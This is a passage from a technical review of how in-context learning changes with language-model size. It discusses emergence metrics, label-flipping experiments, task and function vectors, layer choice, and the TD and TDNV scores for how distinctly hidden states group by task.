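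*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the correct option a higher probability while raising the wrong ones just as much, and so get no better at telling them apart. The Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, can also improve without the model getting better at the task. Lower scores are better. If questions have four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 averages 0.75, though neither uses the question. A smooth improvement on such a metric may therefore include progress unrelated to the task.

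*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps disappear and lists tasks where it still finds them, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion for counting a case as emergent, which requires the range of scores across model sizes to be 100 times the median difference. If that means the difference between neighbouring sizes, a study of three sizes could never meet the criterion, because the range is at most twice the median of the two differences.

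*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. If they are right, a jump in few-shot accuracy may reflect a growing ability to use the demonstrations in the prompt, which is a reason to plot the zero-shot curve next to the few-shot one.

The replies establish that the metric does not explain every jump, but it may still explain any particular one. To check, a researcher can report exact match together with a graded score, such as digit accuracy or the log-probability of the correct answer. Logarithms turn the product p⁵ into a sum, so the three models above would score −1.78, −1.12 and −0.53, rising in nearly equal steps. If the hidden states for different tasks become steadily more distinct as models grow, while exact match stays near zero and then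 rises sharply, the two curves may seem unrelated merely because of the scoring rule.

### Token-loss difference

Some papers use the name "in-context learning" for a quantity that involves no demonstrations. It compares how well a model predicts ordinary text early and late in a passage:

token-loss difference = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Yin and Steinhardt average the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large text collection. If the average loss falls from 2.6 to 2.1, the difference is 0.5, so the 500th token typically receives about 1.6 times as much probability as the 50th.

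The token-loss difference can reflect the many ways a larger context helps a model without requiring it to infer a task, such as repeating names, clarifying the subject and making the writer's style familiar. It can also fail to show improvement with size. If a small model has losses of 3.0 and 2.5 at the two positions and a large one has 2.4 and 1.9, both have a difference of 0.5, although the large model predicts much better at both positions.

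Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function-vector heads strongly affected few-shot accuracy, while ablating induction heads affected it only weakly. In models above 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads had the larger effect on token-loss difference. They believe the distinction between the two measures explains much of the apparent contradiction between their results and earlier work that attributed in-context learning to induction heads. They recommend the name "token-loss difference" because the older name, "ICL score", invites confusion with few-shot accuracy. A finding about one measure is therefore weak evidence of how the other changes with size.

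### Misleading and meaningless labels, 2020 to 2024

The early evidence on size came from GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces Brown and colleagues' averages over 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size under every condition, but it rose faster with demonstrations than without them, so the gain from demonstrations grew with size. The table above shows the opposite pattern.

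Better execution alone could make the gain from demonstrations grow with model size, even if larger models don't encode the task better. Suppose every model identifies the task with probability 0.5 without demonstrations and 0.9 with them. If a small model then carries out the task correctly half the time, its accuracies are 0.25 and 0.45. If a large model does so 90% of the time, its accuracies are 0.45 and 0.81, and the gain rises from 0.20 to 0.36 with no change in encoding. The GPT-3 averages fit all three explanations of a higher score.

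Later experiments changed the labels in the demonstrations to find out what models learn from them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families on seven classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test queries per dataset. In one experiment, they flipped a growing share of the labels, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative", but still scored the answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, accuracy should fall below 50% if the model follows the demonstrations, but hold steady if it relies on what it already knows about sentiment.

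OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with no labels flipped and 22.5% with all labels flipped. Smaller models' scores changed little and often stayed above 50%. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell to about chance but no lower.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

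The PaLM results are the best evidence on the effect of size because those models had the same training data and procedure. Comparisons within the OpenAI families are less reliable because Wei and colleagues did not know the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models and assumed an order. They also classed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like the smaller ones, so their size categories partly depend on the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. Instruction tuning also changed the results at a fixed size. With unrelated labels, the tuned 8B PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned one. But with all labels flipped, none of the tuned PaLM models fell clearly below chance, while untuned PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

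The experiment with unrelated labels favours better encoding over better execution. The model judges the same reviews in both versions, so better execution alone would widen the gap between them as models grow, because a more capable model loses more accuracy when it misidentifies the task. Wei and colleagues found that the gap narrows. The remaining explanation, a shift to different attention heads, could also narrow the gap, and accuracy can't distinguish that from better encoding by the same heads.

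The claim that small models ignore flipped labels needs some qualification. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) repeated the test on open LLaMA and Falcon models, with 100 runs for each setting. Where a model did better than chance with normal labels, flipping them usually lowered its accuracy significantly. The two results are compatible, because a model whose accuracy drops from 85% to 70%, for example, has responded to the flipped labels but still mostly predicts the original ones.

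Pan and colleagues used three versions of each prompt to measure task recognition and task learning separately. The first had correct labels. The second had labels drawn at random from the usual set, so that only task recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all hints about the task from the template. They reassigned these labels for each prompt because even "0" had a negative association. They tested three model families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

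With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as size increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model was about 5 points above. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with size. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Accuracy rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The OPT results varied a lot, which Pan and colleagues suggest may be because those models were undertrained.

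The steep rise supports the idea that larger models encode new mappings better, for the same reason as the foo/bar result. The flat line is harder to interpret. It could mean that small models recognise familiar tasks as well as large ones. But Wei and colleagues' experiments imply that labels influence large models more, so random labels should also reduce their accuracy more, and this could cancel out a real improvement in recognition or execution.

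The balance between the two abilities also depends on training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. Their combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice as large. A larger model's performance may therefore depend partly on how it balances the two abilities, which is closest to the third explanation.

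Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of why wrong labels hurt larger models more. They analyse a one-layer attention model that learns linear regression from demonstrations, and measure its size by r, the number of independent input directions it can use. The best small model keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Now take a task that depends only on directions the small model already covers, and compare it with a larger model that uses r′ directions. After long pretraining prompts, the larger model's squared error is higher by about

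(r′ − r) · (S + σ²) / M

where S is the variance of the correct answers, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and M is the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations and an increase from 4 to 12 directions, the extra error is half of S + σ². The additional directions contain nothing useful for this task, but the larger model still picks up accidental patterns in them. If the task did depend on those directions, the larger model would benefit, because the small one would miss part of the signal.

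Shi and colleagues derive a similar result for a two-layer model in which size is the number of attention heads. They also tested Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations, 1,000 prompts per dataset and five runs. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew, as Wei and colleagues had found. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, Llama 2 70B attended to both the relevant and the irrelevant sentence, while the 13B model attended mainly to the relevant one.

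In this theory, demonstrations influence larger models more, whether or not that helps, which is a version of the first explanation. The third explanation also applies in the two-layer setting, because the larger model has units that the smaller one lacks. Wei and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy under flipped labels as an ability, while Shi and colleagues regard the same behaviour as a weakness. Studies that use noisy datasets should check the labels of their demonstrations, since errors there may reduce the largest model's accuracy the most.

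### Whether demonstrations still help recent models

Most of those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. For newer models, how much demonstrations help depends heavily on the task and the model's training.

Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder MATH, asking for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt. After they corrected the answer extraction, adding eight worked solutions left strong models' accuracy about the same or lowered it. Replacing half the tokens in those solutions with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B, so the model probably made little use of them. Weaker models did benefit, but they weren't always the smaller ones. Llama 2 7B improved clearly, while the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no worked solutions. A chart of gain against size that included both models would mostly show the difference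 in their training.

Few-shot examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. One worked example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%. The DeepSeek models had been trained on reasoning in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses. *TransMode-LLM* found that examples helped in most cases but not for some capable reasoning models, even when the number of examples was chosen to favour them.

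*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* omits demonstrations for harder problems because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons. It reports that this worked for some open base models, but that others, including GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performed much worse without them.

Even strong models depend on demonstrations for some tasks. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports that, on one task, removing the demonstrations cut accuracy from 83.64% to 10.91% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 89.09% to 5.45% for GPT-4o. Without demonstrations, the models may have been unable to solve the problem, or they may only have lacked information about the required answer format.

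To relate few-shot accuracy to task representations, a researcher needs tasks on which the demonstrations supply something the model lacks, and should confirm this at every size before examining hidden states. Base models with short answers and no instruction are the most suitable, because the demonstrations are then the only evidence of what the task is. Instruction-tuned models are less suitable when the prompt already names the task. Reasoning models also write a long text between the last demonstration and the answer, so their accuracy depends on that text as well as on what they inferred from the demonstrations.

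## Finding the layer and token that carry the task

A 32-layer model reading the fruit prompt (ten tokens, counting the commas) produces 320 hidden states, and only some of them carry the task in a form the model can use. To compare task representations across model sizes, researchers first have to choose which layer and token to read. They usually test a candidate representation by moving it from a few-shot prompt into a prompt without demonstrations and checking whether the model then does the task. Two groups published versions of this test in 2023, one using a whole hidden state and the other using the outputs of selected attention heads.

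### Extracting a task vector

Hendel and colleagues use the hidden state at the last arrow, where the model is about to answer. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations of the task, followed by a dummy query such as "plum" in place of the real one.
2. Run the model and store the hidden state of the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on "lemon →", with no demonstrations, and overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer L with the stored vector. Researchers call this kind of replacement activation patching.
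4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "yellow".
5. Repeat this for different values of L on a development set, a group of queries set aside for the purpose, and keep the best layer.

The dummy query matters because the last arrow also receives information from the query. If the first prompt ended in "lemon →", the stored vector might already contain "yellow", and a correct answer would only show that the model can copy it. With "plum" as the dummy query, the layers above L have to compute the colour of a lemon. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query instead, but this led to poor performance.

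The task representation takes some layers to form, and the model needs further layers to use it, so accuracy should peak somewhere in the middle. It did in all seven models tested. The next table gives results for five of them. Each accuracy is an average over 18 tasks with one-token answers, calculated from the published figures for each task.

| Model | Layers | Few-shot accuracy | Accuracy with task vector | Share kept |
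|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 91% |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 91% |
| LLaMA 30B | 60 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 87% |

Without demonstrations or a task vector, the models reached only 10 to 20% accuracy. A single hidden state can thus replace the demonstrations fairly well at every size, but no better in larger models. From LLaMA 7B to 30B, few-shot accuracy rises by about 6 points and accuracy with the task vector by about 2. Nearly all the accuracies for single tasks are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test queries per task. If so, the standard error is about 6 points for one task and about 2 points for the difference between two averages over 18 tasks. The rise in few-shot accuracy is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the rise with the task vector could be.

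Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, the pair with the same number of layers and heads, have almost identical averages but differ greatly on some individual tasks. Accuracy with the task vector falls from 0.98 in the 2.8B model to 0.60 in the 6.9B model on choosing the last item in a list, but rises from 0.26 to 0.46 on translation from English to Spanish. A study with only a few tasks could therefore find that a larger model does better or worse.

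### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vector from attention heads, since only heads move information between positions. They work at the last token of the prompt, as Hendel and colleagues do, but average over many prompts:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and average the output of every head at the last token.
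2. Shuffle the answers in other ten-demonstration prompts, so that they no longer illustrate the task. Run the model on 25 such prompts per task, replacing the output of one head at a time with its average from step 1.
3. Record how much each replacement raises the probability of the correct answer, and average this effect over prompts and tasks.
4. Select the heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
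5. Add the function vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, at a chosen layer, and score the answers.

The effect of head k on one prompt is

P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output of head k replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the shuffled prompt gives "yellow" a probability of 0.10 and the replacement raises it to 0.15, the effect is 0.05, which is close to the largest average effect of any head. That maximum was about 0.053 in GPT-J, a 6B model, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B may spread the computation over more heads, since it has 5,120 of them and Llama 2 7B has only 1,024.

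Todd and colleagues also selected more heads in larger models: 10 for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 each for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX (20B), and 100 for Llama 2 70B. These are 2 to 3% of each model's heads. A fixed number would have left out a larger share of the relevant heads in the larger models.

They score the first token of the answer, and in their main results they count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. The score therefore measures the share of the model's few-shot ability that the function vector restores. This makes model sizes harder to compare, because a larger model answers more queries correctly and so is tested on a different and probably harder set. The results were similar without the filter, at least for GPT-J.

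On six representative tasks without demonstrations, adding the function vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the average hidden state of the last token instead, without selecting heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. The Llama model's much higher score may not be due to size, since GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J and did no better. Llama 2 was also trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other two on less than 0.5 trillion, so training could explain the difference.

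A comparison within Llama 2 avoids that problem. Todd and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model picks the last word in a list and transforms it, for example by naming a country's capital. Average few-shot accuracy is nearly the same in the 13B and 70B models (0.78 and 0.80), but average accuracy with the function vector rises from 0.49 to 0.62. Most of this rise comes from one task, putting the last verb into the past tense, where accuracy goes from 0.22 to 0.93. Without that task, the function-vector average rises from 0.53 to 0.58. On translating the last word into French, accuracy with the function vector falls from 0.32 to 0.13, although few-shot accuracy improves.

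The past-tense jump may partly reflect how the vector is added to the model. Todd and colleagues normally add the whole sum at one layer. In GPT-J, they also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer, which worked about equally well on most tasks but better on the past tense. A low score for one model can therefore mean that its heads contained the information but inserting it at a single layer worked poorly.

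Averaging over 100 prompts removes noise, but it can also hide a difference between models. A small model might represent the task clearly on some prompts and poorly on others, and still yield a good average. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on function vectors averages over many prompts, and they ask how a single prompt forms its own vector. Few-shot accuracy depends on single prompts, so researchers trying to explain it should also extract vectors from single prompts.

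Converting hidden states into words, using the matrix that normally produces the model's output, is an unreliable way to find the right layer. For translation from French to English, LLaMA 13B's task vector converts to words that include "English" and "translate", while Pythia 12B's converts mostly to fragments and common short words. Yet Pythia's vector works better on this task, with an accuracy of 0.68 against 0.54. Todd and colleagues also built vectors that matched the 100 most likely words of a function vector. For antonyms in GPT-J, the original vector gave an accuracy of 48.2%, and the vector built to match it gave 4.8%.

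### Relative depth

Models of different sizes usually have different numbers of layers, so a layer number means little on its own. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 15 has a relative depth of 0.47 in a 32-layer model but only 0.19 in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers.

For their main results, Todd and colleagues added the function vector about a third of the way up each model:

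| Model | Layers | Layer used | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 44 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 0.33 |

They also tried every layer of the three Llama 2 models. At all three sizes, the function vector worked best in the early to middle layers and had almost no effect in the late ones. The drop came at around layers 20 to 25 in the 13B model (a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.63) and after layer 48 in the 70B model (0.60). Layer 26 is a good choice for the 70B model but lies past the drop in the 13B model, so using it for both would have made the smaller model seem to lack a working function vector.

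Hendel and colleagues likewise report that accuracy peaks at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, despite the differences in size and layer count. It is unclear whether they mean the same layer number or the same relative depth. Layer 14, for example, would be at a relative depth of 0.44 in LLaMA 7B but 0.23 in LLaMA 30B. The distinction doesn't matter between Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers.

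Relative depth is a guide to where to search, but the best layer may not be at exactly the same fraction of depth in every model. It is safer to search each model separately and publish the results for every layer. Studies should also state whether they count layers from zero or one, because "layer 15" can mean the sixteenth layer. Some researchers pick the layer that best separates tasks, but insertion may work better at a different layer.

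### Decodable and transferable representations

A hidden state can contain information about which task is in the prompt without being able to make the model perform that task. Li and colleagues measured both properties in the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. These formatting tokens are the same for every task, so hidden states can be compared at the same token across tasks.

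To test whether a hidden state is decodable, they trained a linear classifier to identify the task from it, separately for each layer and token. With 14 simple tasks, guessing would be right about 7% of the time. To test whether a hidden state is transferable, they inserted it at the corresponding token of a prompt without demonstrations, much as Hendel and colleagues did, and scored the model's answers by exact match.

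The task was almost perfectly decodable at all the formatting tokens once the prompt contained at least one full demonstration. Vocabulary could explain part of this, because a prompt full of countries looks different from one full of verbs. But decoding accuracy stayed high among nine list tasks that use the same vocabulary, such as choosing the first word or reversing the order. In the transfer test, however, the colon just before the answer supplied working task vectors, while the other formatting tokens restored almost no accuracy on most tasks.

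The information that identifies a task is partly the same at tokens that can transfer it and tokens that can't. When Li and colleagues took the hidden state of the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the final colon instead, it partly restored the task. They also trained classifiers on the other formatting tokens in layer 29 of the 27B model and tested them on the final colon. The classifiers identified the task every time for simple tasks, and about 75% of the time for tasks that rearrange or select from lists.

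Decoding accuracy alone is therefore a weak measure for comparing model sizes. If a classifier is nearly perfect on a smaller model, it can't show further improvement in a larger one. It can also succeed at tokens where the hidden state has no measurable power to make the model do the task. The final token before the answer is the best place to look for a difference that could affect accuracy.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32. On 12 of the 14 simple tasks, task vectors from longer prompts restored more accuracy, roughly in proportion to the rise in few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, the task vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on these tasks at all three Gemma sizes, although the models learned from the additional demonstrations.

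Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, and the model may not condense this process into one hidden state. Alternatively, the vector may contain what is needed, but inserting it doesn't restart the process.

Qwen3 also failed on counting at all three sizes, as well as on translating from English to French and choosing the first of five words, so the lists of difficult tasks differ between the families. These lists show little about the effect of size because they include only tasks on which the vector fails at every size. They would omit a task that fails at 4B and succeeds at 27B, which would be the most interesting case here.

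As demonstrations accumulated, task vectors for the same task generally became shorter and less variable in Gemma 3, but tended to become longer and more variable in some Qwen3 models. The lower variance in Gemma 3 fits the idea that more evidence makes the representation more stable, but shortening the vectors lowers the variance by itself. If every vector becomes 10% shorter, the variance falls by 19% with no change in direction. A study that compares models by the spread of their hidden states should therefore give every model the same number of demonstrations and correct for vector length.

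Function vectors led to the same conclusions about tokens in Qwen3, but Li and colleagues could not get them to work in Gemma 3. They suspect the added vector was too weak because of how Gemma 3 normalises hidden states and because those states grow in length in later layers. Comparing Gemma 3 models with function vectors would therefore require a new way to scale the vectors.

### How a coarse layer search can penalise the largest model

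Li and colleagues chose the layer for each task with prompts of eight demonstrations and 50 development queries. They tried every third layer in the 4B and 12B models and every sixth in the 27B model, and the wider spacing is more likely to miss the best layer. Suppose two models have the same curve, with accuracy peaking at 0.80 at layer 26 and falling by 0.03 with each layer away from it. A search of layers 2, 5, 8 and so on includes layer 26 and finds 0.80. A search of layers 5, 11, 17 and so on skips from 23 to 29 and finds 0.71, so the second model would seem 9 points worse at storing the task in one vector.

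That is the worst case. Averaged over all possible positions of the peak, the nearest candidate is two thirds of a layer away in the finer search and one and a half layers away in the coarser one, a loss of 2 and 4.5 points on this curve. The curve may also be flatter in a model with more layers, because each layer does less of the computation. However, the search in the 27B model covered only layers with global attention, so it would have missed any better layer with local attention.

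Random error also affects the search. With 50 queries and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.065, more than the difference between neighbouring layers in the example, so the search will often pick a layer slightly worse than the best. This won't inflate the reported accuracy, because Li and colleagues measured it on the remaining queries.

A researcher with the original results could check the effect of the wider spacing without running the models again, because every layer in the coarser series is also in the finer one. They could restrict the 4B and 12B models to layers 5, 11, 17 and so on, choose the best layer again, and see how far accuracy falls. If it falls by about as much as the 27B model trails the others on some task, the wider spacing could explain that gap.

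### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Most of the tasks so far have answers of one word or less. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range on Llama-3-8B. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and used other language models to produce at least 30 input-output pairs for each of 3,096 tasks. The tasks include classifying headlines, rewriting sentences and converting text between formats. Many have no single correct answer, so a language model scored each response from 0 to 10, once for correctness and once for format.

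In a search of all layers on 1,000 of the tasks, layer 15 (the relative depth of 0.47 given above) gave the best average result, but the average correctness score was still below 3. Results peaked clearly at that layer for some types of task, such as classifying and converting, while the layer made hardly any difference for others, such as editing and describing. Given "World Cup football results" and a task vector for sorting topics, the model answered "Sports". When the task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, it only repeated the sentence, although it could do the task with demonstrations.

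Format scores were higher than correctness scores. With the task vector, the model often gave the right kind of answer but not the correct one. Exact-match scoring would count such an answer as a complete failure, so it can fail to distinguish a partly successful vector from no vector.

To find out where the missing information was, Tikhonov and colleagues had the language model extract the colour, city and model name from descriptions of cars into a structured record. At each step they inserted the hidden state from the matching token in the last demonstration's record. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

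| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model name | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow had practically no effect. The improvements for the three labels are weak evidence, because the same label follows in the demonstration and the inserted state could contain it. The improvements for the values are better evidence, because the demonstration might describe a green car in Berlin and the new text a red one in Sydney, so the inserted state has to convey something like "give this car's colour here". The model seems to form a separate representation for each part of the record shortly before it needs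 that representation.

Tasks with short answers can also lack a single task vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a local task vector first forms at each demonstration's answer. In later layers, these merge into one global vector on some tasks, but not on categorisation tasks, where inferring the rule takes several demonstrations. On those tasks, a search at the final token could find no task vector at any layer, even if the model has inferred the rule.

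Tikhonov and colleagues tested only one model, so their study can't show whether larger models fit more of a complex task into one vector. Li and colleagues provide some evidence from prompts that combine different tasks, such as giving the opposite of one word and the maker of a product. At every size, the vector from the final colon supported the first answer but not the later ones. When they took the hidden state of the comma between the answers from a few-shot prompt and inserted it, accuracy on the next answer was 0.46, 0.30 and 0.41 in Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, and 0.20, 0.29 and 0.25 in Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B. Accuracy didn't change steadily with size in either family.

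## Scoring how distinctly a layer represents tasks

After choosing a layer and a token, a researcher can collect hidden states from many prompts and check how well they group by task. Comparing model sizes requires a score for this grouping, and researchers have proposed two main ones. Task decodability (TD) is the share of hidden states whose task can be predicted correctly by a vote among their nearest neighbours. Task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) divides the spread of hidden states within tasks by the distance between tasks, so lower values mean better separation. Both scores can change with a model's width, its number of layers or the choice of tasks, even if the model represents the tasks no more distinctly.

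### Task decodability

Han and colleagues introduced TD with two sets of six tasks. Each demonstration in the first set pairs a sentence with its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the second, it pairs two five-digit binary numbers with the result of a bitwise operator. AND gives 1 where both digits are 1, OR where at least one is, and XOR where exactly one is. NAND, NOR and XNOR give the opposite results. Each set also has a Null class with random answers, so there is no task to infer.

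The score takes four steps:

1. For each task, run 100 prompts and store the hidden state of the last token before the answer, after a given layer.
2. Take one hidden state out of the pool and find the ten nearest to it among the rest.
3. Guess the task that is most common among those ten.
4. Repeat this for every hidden state and calculate the share of correct guesses.

As a formula,

TD = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ẑᵢ = zᵢ]

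where M is the number of hidden states, zᵢ is the true task of state i, ẑᵢ is the guess, and the bracket counts as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the ten nearest neighbours of an AND state are five AND, three NOR and two XOR states, the guess is AND, which is correct. The definition doesn't say how to break ties or which distance to use. Straight-line distance depends on the length of the vectors and cosine distance only on their direction, so studies should report which they used.

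With seven classes, including Null, random guessing would give a TD of about 0.14. In Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations, the average TD was 0.68 for parts of speech and 0.43 for bitwise operators. Han and colleagues calculated TD at every layer and used the best layer for each set of tasks: layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for operators. With ten demonstrations, AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions still overlapped with the Null class.

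### Task-distance normalized variance

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, adapted TDNV from a measure for classifiers. They first calculate the mean hidden state h̄ₜ of each task t, and then the average squared distance of the task's N hidden states from that mean:

varₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ,ₜ − h̄ₜ‖²

TDNV compares these variances with the squared distance between the means, for every ordered pair of different tasks:

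TDNV = Σₜ Σₜ′≠ₜ (varₜ + varₜ′) / (2 ‖h̄ₜ − h̄ₜ′‖²)

Suppose two tasks have variances of 2 and 4 in one layer, and the squared distance between their means is 6. Their ratio is (2 + 4) / (2 × 6) = 0.5. If the variances in a later layer are 1 and 2 and the squared distance is 10, the ratio falls to (1 + 2) / (2 × 10) = 0.15. In the later layer, the hidden states are closer to their own task's mean and the two means are farther apart. Either change alone would lower the ratio.

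Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple both the variances and the squared distance, so the ratio would stay the same. This is an advantage over comparing raw variances, which rose with the number of demonstrations in some Qwen3 models as the vectors grew longer.

As printed, the formula adds up the ratios without dividing by the number of pairs, so TDNV grows with the number of tasks. If every pair had a ratio of 0.15, TDNV would be 3 for five tasks (20 ordered pairs) and 13.5 for ten tasks (90 pairs). However, Jiang and colleagues interpret a value below 1 to mean that the variance within tasks is smaller than the distance between them. That threshold makes sense for an average over pairs but not for a sum, since a sum of 1 over 20 pairs means an average ratio of only 0.05, so they may have divided by the number of pairs in practice.

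The project page for *From Compression to Expansion* gives the same undivided formula and lists the code as coming soon. The work has since appeared under a new title, *From Compression to Expression*. Anyone comparing new values with the published ones should check the formula in that version and in any released code. Within one study, the division doesn't affect which model scores lower, as long as every model is given the same tasks.

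Even after dividing by the number of pairs, one close pair can dominate the average. Ten tasks form 45 unordered pairs. Suppose 44 of them have a ratio of 0.1 in a small model and one has a ratio of 5, for an average of 0.21. In a larger model, the close pair improves to 1 while the other 44 worsen to 0.15. The average falls to 0.17, which looks like better separation, although 44 of the 45 pairs are less distinct. Reporting the median or the full table of pairs would show that most pairs worsened.

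TDNV also assumes that the hidden states of each task form a single compact group. Suppose half the prompts for each of two tasks end in "lemon →" and half in "plum →", and these queries shift the hidden state by 3 in opposite directions. This shift alone gives each task a variance of 9. If the task means are 2 apart at right angles to the shift, the ratio is 9/4 = 2.25, which suggests poor separation. But if little else varies, each state's nearest neighbours share both its task and its query, so TD is close to 1. It helps to report both scores because they fail in different ways.

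### The fall and rise of TDNV across layers

Jiang and colleagues used ten simple tasks in two sets:

| Letter tasks | List tasks |
|---|---|
| Copy the letter | Give the first item |
| Give the next letter | Give the last item |
| Give the previous letter | Give the number of items |
| Give the letter two places later | Give the first item in upper case |
| Change to upper case | Give the last item in upper case |

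The score uses the hidden state of the last token, as in the task-vector method, from 100 prompts per task. Each prompt has 15 demonstrations by default. The letter tasks all use the same queries, so any difference between them must come from the demonstrations. For example, the correct answer after "c →" is "d" if the demonstrations show the next letter and "C" if they show upper case.

In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the study's default model, TDNV fell across the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle layers and then rose. TDNV followed the same pattern in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

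Two other measurements help explain the shape. The accuracy of task vectors taken from each layer rose as TDNV fell and peaked where TDNV was lowest. The researchers also measured early-exit accuracy by applying the model's output matrix directly to the hidden state of a middle layer and checking whether the most likely token was correct. This accuracy stayed low until the TDNV minimum and then rose quickly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the early layers compress the demonstrations into a representation of the task and the later layers combine it with the query to produce the answer.

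Two next-letter prompts with different queries need different answers, such as "d" and "k", so their hidden states have to move apart before the output. TDNV counts this movement as spread within the task, so its rise in the later layers doesn't mean that the model has lost the task. A comparison of model sizes should use the middle layers, since a larger model could have a higher TDNV in the last layer because it had worked out its answers more fully.

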